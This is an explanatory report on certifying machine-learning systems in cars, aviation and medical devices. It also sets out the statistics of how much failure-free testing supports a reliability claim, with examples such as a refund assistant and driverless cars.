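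A good requirement for a pedestrian detector would limit missed pedestrians per approach, at a stated light level, rather than missed frames. Suppose the detector gets ten camera frames before the car has to start braking, and at dusk it misses people in dark coats in 20% of frames. The coat, the road and the light hardly change from one frame to the next, so a network that misses someone once will probably miss them again. The chance of missing them in all ten frames is therefore probably much higher than 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, which is what it would be if the misses were independent. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists performance measures for single pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets, of which the sequence measures are the relevant ones for braking.

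The AI team then has to examine its data. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. For the dusk failure, the team might find that the training set contains thousands of pedestrians at noon but only a few dozen at dusk, nearly all in light clothing. It would then set a minimum number of pedestrians in dark clothing for each light level, collect the images, retrain the network and test it on separate data. After release, the document calls for carmakers to collect data from the road and periodically re-evaluate their case that the AI is safe. It also covers retraining, revalidation and renewed approval before a new version goes into cars.

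For a learned component, it can be hard to tell a fault from an insufficiency. If the people who labelled the training images missed pedestrians in dark coats, they made a development mistake, like a software bug, but the finished network does what its training led it to do. One advantage of ISO/PAS 8800 is that the team does not have to decide which kind of problem it is before fixing it. The document also has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies to functions that need awareness of their surroundings. For example, ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, while ISO 21448 does not.

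ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit on how often the detector may miss someone. According to ISO, AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead write its own assurance argument. The consultancy exida (2025) complains that it can be unclear how to meet the document's data requirements. It recommends identifying the factors that affect the model's behaviour, checking that the training and test sets cover their full range, and using the model only within that range. This method does not reveal factors that nobody has listed, so it would have caught the shortage of dusk images only if somebody had listed light level.

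### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation has a much stricter target: on large aircraft, a failure condition that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of all pitch control, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to European guidance on the rule, this figure comes from historical accident rates. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the one accident per ten million hours among them leaves one per billion hours for each, so the target applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole.

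Engineers can calculate such rates, like the levels in IEC 61508, for random hardware failures but not for software faults. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts the working life of all aircraft of one type at about 10⁹ hours and the time available for testing at about 10⁵. After 10⁵ hours without a failure, the chance of another 10⁵ without one is about 50%.

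Certification therefore depends on evidence that the software contains no faults in the first place. If p is the probability that it has none, and f is the probability that faulty software fails in any one hour, the chance of surviving n hours is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If careful scrutiny justifies a p of 0.9, the chance of a failure-free life is at least 90%, however long the aircraft fly. That is not enough on its own, because one in ten aircraft types would probably have faulty software. Rushby argues that experience in flight has to supply the remaining confidence. But to justify a high p, an assessor needs requirements, a visible design and records of how people developed the software, and a learned system has little of this beyond its training data.

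### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C to establish confidence in their software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for none. At the higher levels, developers break each requirement down into detailed ones, write code to meet those, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code without a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, since untested code may do something nobody intended.

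An aircraft may be required to sound a warning when it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. In conventional code, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the altitude with 500 and check the wheels, along with the tests for both. If a neural network learned the same behaviour from examples, the reviewer would find only code that multiplies and adds numbers. That code is easy to trace to a requirement to do this arithmetic, but the decision to sound the warning depends on thousands of weights, and no particular weight corresponds to 500 feet.

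Full test coverage also shows almost nothing about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Ordinary code takes many tests to cover fully, and doing so can expose forgotten branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, add that developers train networks on powerful computers but run them on much smaller ones in the aircraft, which can subtly alter the outputs.

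### Learning assurance as the replacement

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. It keeps the existing requirements-based process for the aircraft system and adds "learning assurance" for the parts that learn. EASA describes learning assurance as planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the result performs well enough on new data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) draws the process as a W by adding a second V, for data and training, to the V-shaped diagram engineers use for ordinary development.

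Collins Aerospace has built a suitable example, a small neural network that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Under EASA's approach, the developer of such a network would work roughly as follows:

1. Define the operating envelope, which EASA calls the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for the learned part. The ranges can depend on one another. For example, a heavy aircraft cannot cruise as high as a light one, so the envelope should exclude that combination.
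2. Set requirements for the data, such as accuracy, completeness and how well it represents real flights, and verify that the data meets them.
3. Train the network, and record the data, settings and tools so that an auditor can trace how each version came about.
4. Test the trained network on independent data, and put a number on how much worse it could perform in operation.
5. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
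6. Verify the converted network against its requirements, and have the data and the learning process checked independently.

With 10,000 independent test cases, the fourth step can use Hoeffding's inequality to establish with 99% confidence that the true error rate is no more than about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. This holds only if real flights resemble the test cases. Such a margin may be acceptable for recommending an altitude, but it is too wide to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

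The whole process depends on the operating envelope, which developers may find hard to define. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a German Aerospace Center study, notes that EASA specifies properties of the envelope but gives developers no format or method for defining it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) offers one method. It lists the parameters that define the envelope, whereas carmakers usually describe driving scenarios, and it classifies the kinds of data a model could encounter in operation. These categories help engineers decide what the model must handle and what to leave to the rest of the aircraft.

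Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the draft, which draws a boundary around one or more models and the data processing they need, and treats everything inside as a single "machine learning constituent". Conventional standards still apply outside the boundary. Inside it, safety means performing above set thresholds and accepting a certain level of error. The presentation also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. The two positions are compatible only if "correct" means meeting the threshold, in which case a network can be correct and still give some wrong answers.

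### Status of the aviation rules and what they exclude

The aviation documents distinguish three ways of training a model. In supervised learning, the training data includes the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the model is trained to find patterns in data that doesn't include the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards by trial and error.

| Document | Status | Learning covered |
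|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Supervised only |

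The proposed rules are the first stage of EASA's rulemaking on AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the rules set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that a second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI among the subjects left for later. EASA (2026) also explores advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, in the proposed Issue 03.

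The joint standard is late. In August 2025, its committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 now aims to publish it by the end of 2026 and plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

EASA's Issue 02 and the draft joint standard both require the model to stop learning before approval, and both keep machine learning out of the most critical airborne software. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only up to level C and unsupervised learning only at level D. The joint standard also stops at level C. For air traffic control equipment, the draft standard allows one software level that EASA's guidance initially excludes, so a supplier could follow the standard and still fail to meet EASA's conditions.

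The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Collins submitted its altitude network at level D, with a description of the design and operating envelope, the training data and process, and the test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA agreed with Collins on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA also limits its first approvals to models that no longer learn. For early uses, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly recommends supervised learning and models that stay fixed within a defined operating envelope.

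### Medical devices: approving updates in advance

A frozen model is a problem in medicine because hospitals' scanners, patients and ways of working change. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device with more than minimal risk. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), manufacturers would have to make a new submission each time they wanted to modify a device significantly. That discourages them from retraining a model even when retraining would improve it.

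A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of changes to a device in advance. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), in August 2025. The manufacturer submits the plan as part of its application to sell the device. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), this applies to all three main routes to market: one for devices similar to those already on sale, one for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and one for the riskiest devices.

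Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. If a later update stays within the approved plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The FDA also asks manufacturers to say whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

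Suppose a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans finds 95% of bleeds when it is approved. Two years later, many hospitals have bought new scanners, and it finds only 90%. This is drift, a change in the data that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. The approved plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from the new scanners and release the new version to hospitals straight away, provided that it finds at least 95% of bleeds in fresh test images from old and new scanners and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer would need to make a new submission if it also wanted the program to look for tumours, because that is a different use.

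The plan therefore speeds up the response to drift, but someone still has to notice it. To measure the fall in accuracy, the manufacturer needs confirmed diagnoses from the hospitals, including for scans that the program did not flag. A plan can specify how the manufacturer will collect these diagnoses and what drop in accuracy will trigger retraining.

Retraining also creates statistical problems that a good plan has to anticipate. If the manufacturer tests one update after another on the same images, it will tend to keep the versions that happen to suit those images, and the measured accuracy will be too high. If radiologists have started to rely on the program, their diagnoses may repeat its mistakes, and retraining on those diagnoses would reinforce the mistakes. Fresh test images and diagnoses made without the program's help reduce both problems but cost money.

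### Comparing the three approaches

Aviation has the strictest numerical target, 10⁻⁹, but its current guidance excludes machine learning from the software for which that target matters most. ISO 26262 sets hourly failure-rate targets for car hardware, while ISO/PAS 8800 lets each project decide what rate of missed pedestrians is acceptable. The FDA's change control guidance sets no common accuracy threshold for all devices, but an individual plan can contain exact thresholds, which the FDA reviews before the manufacturer uses them. For a patient, a reviewed threshold of 95% on relevant images is probably more useful than a stricter number that applies only to hardware.

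The industries differ most on learning after deployment. Under EASA's current guidance, an airline cannot let the altitude network learn from each flight, and a retrained version would have to be assessed as a new model. A carmaker can retrain its detector with data from the road but should validate and approve it again before release. A medical device manufacturer can get a retraining procedure approved before the new model exists. This gives up some control, because the FDA does not examine every version, but it reduces the time patients spend with a model known to be out of date. The same approach would be harder to justify in aviation, where a bad update could affect a whole fleet before there were enough flight hours to reveal the problem.

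General-purpose models, such as large language models, fit badly into the standards for all three industries. EASA left them for later issues of its guidance, and EASA (2026) still lists them among emerging technologies for discussion. ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude any AI method, but a team following the standard must define the inputs for which its safety argument holds. This is easier for a camera system that detects pedestrians than for a model that accepts any sentence. A medical device manufacturer could build on another company's language model, but it could not describe in advance the changes that company might make, so it would need a fixed version or control over when updates arrive.

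Engineers who find the rules too strict have a good case in aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that machine learning may help with tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility. Under its guidance, EASA will not initially accept a neural network for such a function if losing the function could be catastrophic, even if pilots crash more often without the network. EASA acknowledges that current machine learning may be unable to meet some of the guidance's objectives, and that some applicants are turning to AI that uses explicit rules because of aviation's safety standards.

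EASA also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items within a learned constituent. Conventional practice can allow a lower level for a component when an independent component protects against its failures. Rushby favours such a design, in which a simple monitor with explicit safety requirements overrides the learned system when necessary. He believes such monitors would have prevented the Uber crash and two fatal Tesla crashes, although false alarms would be dangerous too. EASA's restriction makes it harder for developers to get credit for adding a monitor. It is reasonable while regulators have so little experience, but it should be among the first restrictions they lift if monitors prove reliable in service.

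Others think the rules accept too much. Rushby doubts that anyone knows how to measure whether training data is comprehensive enough, which weakens any approval that depends on the data being complete. exida's complaint about ISO/PAS 8800 is similar, since a team can follow the whole dataset process and still overlook people in dark coats at dusk. In medicine, manufacturers propose their own thresholds, and Knobbe Martens reports that the FDA's guidance documents are only recommendations and create no legally enforceable duties.

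Gaps in training data are much more dangerous when no one is there to catch the resulting mistakes. If the altitude network meets conditions missing from its training data, it may suggest a poor altitude, but the pilot can ignore the suggestion, though the flight may burn some extra fuel. A pedestrian detector in a car without an attentive driver has no such protection. Yet the altitude network has to meet stricter rules on learning, while the carmaker decides for itself how much evidence about dusk conditions is enough.

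## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A claim that a system's failure rate is at or below a given limit requires a minimum amount of evidence, which can be calculated statistically. The calculation is simplest for a test with no failures.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the refund assistant fails on a share p of requests, and a tester tries it on n requests picked independently and at random from real use. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

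(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred clean requests therefore support a claim of at most one failure in 100, and a claim of at most one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the testing needed for the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. At 95% confidence, a function that rarely has to act needs 30 clean demands for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A function that works continuously needs 300,000 clean hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4.

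The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would fail one or more times in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the chance that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand. A good system can also fail the test. An assistant that errs once in 100,000 requests has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 without an error, and one that errs once in 10,000 has a 5% chance. In practice, developers need a system about ten times better than the claim they want to prove.

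The test can continue after a failure. The tester needs about 47,000 requests in total if there is one failure and about 63,000 if there are two. These totals apply only if the developers don't change the assistant during the test, because repairing the fault makes it a different assistant.

British engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the test used 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99% confidence that the software fails at most once per 10,000 demands. However, the simulated demands were not a representative sample of real ones, so the test could not directly support that claim. The experts settled for one failure per 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough when they re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

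### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or more than a million years. With n copies running side by side, the first failure should take 10¹⁰/n hours to appear. For 10,000 copies that is a million hours, or 114 years. A clean test at 95% confidence would take three times as long. Per hour, this target is ten times stricter than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but even aviation's limit would need 34 clean years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that a developer could rarely afford more than ten.

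Developers usually repair faults as they find them, and reliability growth models, such as Musa's, extrapolate from the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair divides the probability by about four.

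If the system handles ten inputs a second, the mission target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, and the fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so the developers would wait about 340,000 years to find it. For the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A growth model therefore saves very little testing, because the last few bugs are about as rare as the failures the test was supposed to rule out. These estimates also assume that the line continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

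*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the mean time to failure only 3.6 times longer. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarely triggered. In data on some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and the earlier test record contains no information about it. For safety-critical software, Littlewood advises treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free trials since the last repair.

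Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is 50%, as in Rushby's example of an aircraft type with 10⁵ hours of testing. The formula also works with requests in place of hours. If the refund assistant passes 30,000 test requests and the shop then handles 10,000 a month, or 120,000 a year, the chance of a full year without a failure is 30,000/(30,000 + 120,000), or 20%.

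An observer who wants better odds has to start with a strong belief in the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median of a million hours to failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts. A good development process does not justify that much confidence. Even if a company's method has worked in all ten of its past projects, the same kind of calculation gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of working in the next. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might meet an extreme target, but think nobody could know this until it had been in service for a very long time. Like Butler and Finelli, they also reject multiplying the small failure rates of separately written versions, because such versions cannot be assumed to fail independently.

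### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developer would need

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate, rather than showing that it is below a limit, takes far longer. To estimate it to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

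The number of miles needed depends on what counts as a failure. Police-reported crashes are much more common than deaths, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show a crash rate no higher than that of human drivers. Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, because seat belts and air bags will keep preventing deaths whoever is driving. Bishop estimated from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year.

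This is a sensible way to get an early answer, but it assumes that crashes of driverless cars are about as deadly as other crashes. A car that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would look safer than it is.

### Systems that receive few inputs

Butler and Finelli found an exception. Their target limits the probability of failure per mission, so a system that receives fewer inputs during a mission can fail on a larger share of them and still meet the target, and a tester needs fewer trials. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure for the same 10⁻⁹ target is as follows.

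| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They gave this result little weight because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. They also warned that slower systems usually do more computing per input, and that someone has to check each answer. But many AI applications handle separate requests, and a tester can run many copies at once. If the refund assistant takes 20 seconds per request, 100 copies running in parallel can handle 30,000 requests in less than two hours.

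Conventional software can be tested much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could try every possible input to a program with three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, about 134 million combinations, within a day. In under eight minutes, it could run the 4.6 million tests needed to show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs. No tester can try every input to a language model that accepts any sentence, so its reliability can only be estimated from a sample of inputs.

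### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers can also combine a clean record with evidence from before the test. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details that the assessor had no real basis for choosing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε", and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

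For a clean record, these beliefs take a simple form. The 90% goes entirely on the rate ε, because a clean record is less likely at ε than at any lower rate. The other 10% goes on a rate just above the claimed limit p, because among unacceptable systems that one is the hardest to expose. With a prior confidence of θ, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the claim of at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

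Suppose a shop is 90% confident, from earlier evidence, that its assistant fails at most once in 100,000 requests, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. After 8,300 requests without a failure, (1 − ε)^n is about 0.92 and (1 − p)^n is about 0.44, so the formula gives 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), which is 95%. The shop needed less than a third of the 30,000 requests. It would need about 33,000 with a prior confidence of 50% and about 57,000 with 10%.

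For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The method also requires much more testing when failures occur. If 43 people die during testing of a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, an assessor who started with 90% confidence needs 79 billion miles in total, compared with about 5 billion in RAND's calculation. Under this method, no failure-free record, however long, can justify a claim stricter than ε.

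The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the prior confidence, so the reliability claim depends on the evidence for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on simulation, the record of similar systems, and simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means. A shop that starts out 90% confident in a language model with no safeguards is mostly assuming the reliability it wants to demonstrate. Its confidence is better justified if ordinary code checks the customer's identity and limits each payout, because engineers know how to verify that code.

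### Accelerated and simulated tests

A random sample contains few of the cases most likely to cause failures. In importance sampling, the tester includes more of these cases and then weights the results to correct for this. If a kind of request makes up 0.1% of real traffic but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure in the overall estimate.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor. A random test of 30,000 requests would include only about 30 impostors. If a tester instead writes 3,000 realistic impostor requests and the assistant refuses them all, the tester can put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its failure rate for impostors. Impostors then add at most one failure per million requests overall, which would take about three million random requests to show. The other 99.9% of traffic still needs its own test, and targeted tests don't help with kinds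 of failure that nobody has thought of.

Simulation can supply rare events in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is far more than RAND's 275 million miles, but simulated miles can replace road miles only if the simulated cameras, weather and pedestrians behave like real ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that accelerated methods typically need detailed data, complete prior beliefs or validated simulation models. For the refund assistant, a second language model could play the customers. Its messages would probably be clearer and more alike than those of real people, so a test with no failures would overstate the assistant's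 reliability.

### What formal verification can prove about neural networks

Formal verification could avoid the need for sampling. A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. A typical property is that small changes to an image's pixel brightness never change the label.

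Many tools calculate limits on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces negative results with zero. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. This proves that the output exceeds 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. The tool then uses these limits to calculate limits for the next layer. The limits usually get looser with each layer, until they are too wide to prove anything. The tool can then split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and check each one, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

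Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verification tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing per set. The problems covered the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which have only 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Proofs for networks as large as VGG-16 usually concern very small changes to particular images. One team also used a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

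Even a successful proof of this kind does not give a failure rate, because it covers only the surroundings of one input and does not show how often such inputs occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often each small region of inputs will occur in use and what share of that region the model gets wrong. Combining these estimates across regions gives the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. This method usefully connects robustness with reliability, but its result is still an estimate rather than a proof.

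Size is one obstacle to verifying the refund assistant. Another is that nobody can describe "all messages from customers who are not owed a refund" precisely enough for a verification tool. Littlewood and Strigini similarly pointed out that a proof about ordinary software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong.

Proving something about a small conventional component is more realistic. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a simple backup. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no faults. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²). Showing this by direct testing would have taken millions of demands. The 99% confidence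 also needs good evidence, which is easier to get for a few lines of code than for a language model.

### Matching the test to real use

The calculation 3/n is valid only if the test requests have the same operational profile as future requests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two profiles must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occasionally occurs in real use, the software will fail despite its perfect test record. Many phrases may similarly get a language model to ignore its instructions, and fraudsters will look for them.

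A change in the mix of requests can invalidate a reliability claim even without fraud. Suppose the 30,000 clean test requests included 300 gift returns. For gift returns, the test shows only that the failure rate is at most 3/300, or 1%. If they make up 20% of requests in January, gift returns alone could raise the overall failure rate to 0.2%, 20 times the claimed limit. In 2021, Dong and colleagues knew of only two recent studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine learning.

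The test requests must also be independent. If a tester produces 30,000 messages by rewording 300 originals 100 times each, and the assistant handles all versions of an original the same way, the test contains only 300 trials. It supports a limit of 1%, not 0.01%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure makes the next more or less likely. When messages in a conversation affect one another, it is safest to count the whole conversation as one trial.

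The zero-failure bound still holds when a model's answers are random, as long as the random choices in each trial are independent and are made the same way as in use. Traditional safety engineering, by contrast, relies on deterministic behaviour to make systems testable, as Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI*. A model that answers a message correctly once may still answer the same message wrongly another time, as Rabanser and colleagues found with agents.

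### Checking the answers

The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a checker catches only 80% of them, 30,000 requests with no detected failures support the same claim as 24,000 would with perfect checking, so the tester needs 37,500 to support the original claim. That increase is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the checker misses failures at random. If the checker is another language model that makes the same mistake about the refund policy as the assistant, it may miss every failure of that kind, and more trials will not help. False alarms are less dangerous, but people have to review them. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 requests.

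Checking was the slow part even in Ashmore's tests of conventional software. Without it, each core could have run about a million tests a second instead of 320.

Sometimes nobody can observe whether a system made the right decision. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that makes a driverless car brake when it expects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented a crash. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which requires a model of the other road users. Similarly, if a refund assistant refuses a suspected fraudster who never writes again, nobody learns whether the suspicion was correct. Salako and Muhammad also show that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

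### New versions and new surroundings

If Littlewood's rule for repaired programs applies to AI, each new version of a model resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a month and whose vendor changes the model every two months will never collect 30,000 failure-free requests from one version. It can run a new test before each change, but it should not keep reusing the same requests, because developers will gradually adapt the assistant to them.

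Evidence about the old version can support a claim about the new one if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it matched human drivers. They calculate that if the assessor is certain the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the old version's safety, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it. Language models often get better on average while getting worse at particular tasks, so even 80% certainty may be too high for them.

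The same problem arises when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for future work.

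### Which targets an ordinary application can reach

For applications that handle separate requests, checking the answers is likely to cost more than running the tests. The table assumes that a person needs two minutes to check each answer.

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean requests needed (95% confidence) | Time to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
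| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours |

Even a small shop can test for one failure in 100, and most companies could afford to test for one in 1,000. Testing for one in 10,000 takes about six months of one person's work, so it is realistic for a vendor with many customers, or where ordinary code can check most answers against an order database. Testing for one in 100,000 is possible only with a very good automatic checker, a model that doesn't change, and a mix of requests that the tester knows well. For anything stricter, tests of the whole application are unlikely to be convincing. The developer should then make the narrower claim that a particular kind of harm, such as a payout above $500, is very rare, and support that claim with evidence about the conventional code that prevents the harm.

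AI agents that carry out long tasks are harder to test because each trial is a whole task. If a task costs $5 to run, 30,000 trials cost $150,000, not including the cost of checking the results. For agents, one failure in 1,000 tasks is probably the strictest limit that most developers can test.

Testing before release cannot show that a system is reliable enough if it controls something continuously and could kill people. No such test can show that an aircraft's software fails less than once in a billion hours, or that a new driverless car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to settle the question for cars, but the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

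## Whether redundant AI models fail together

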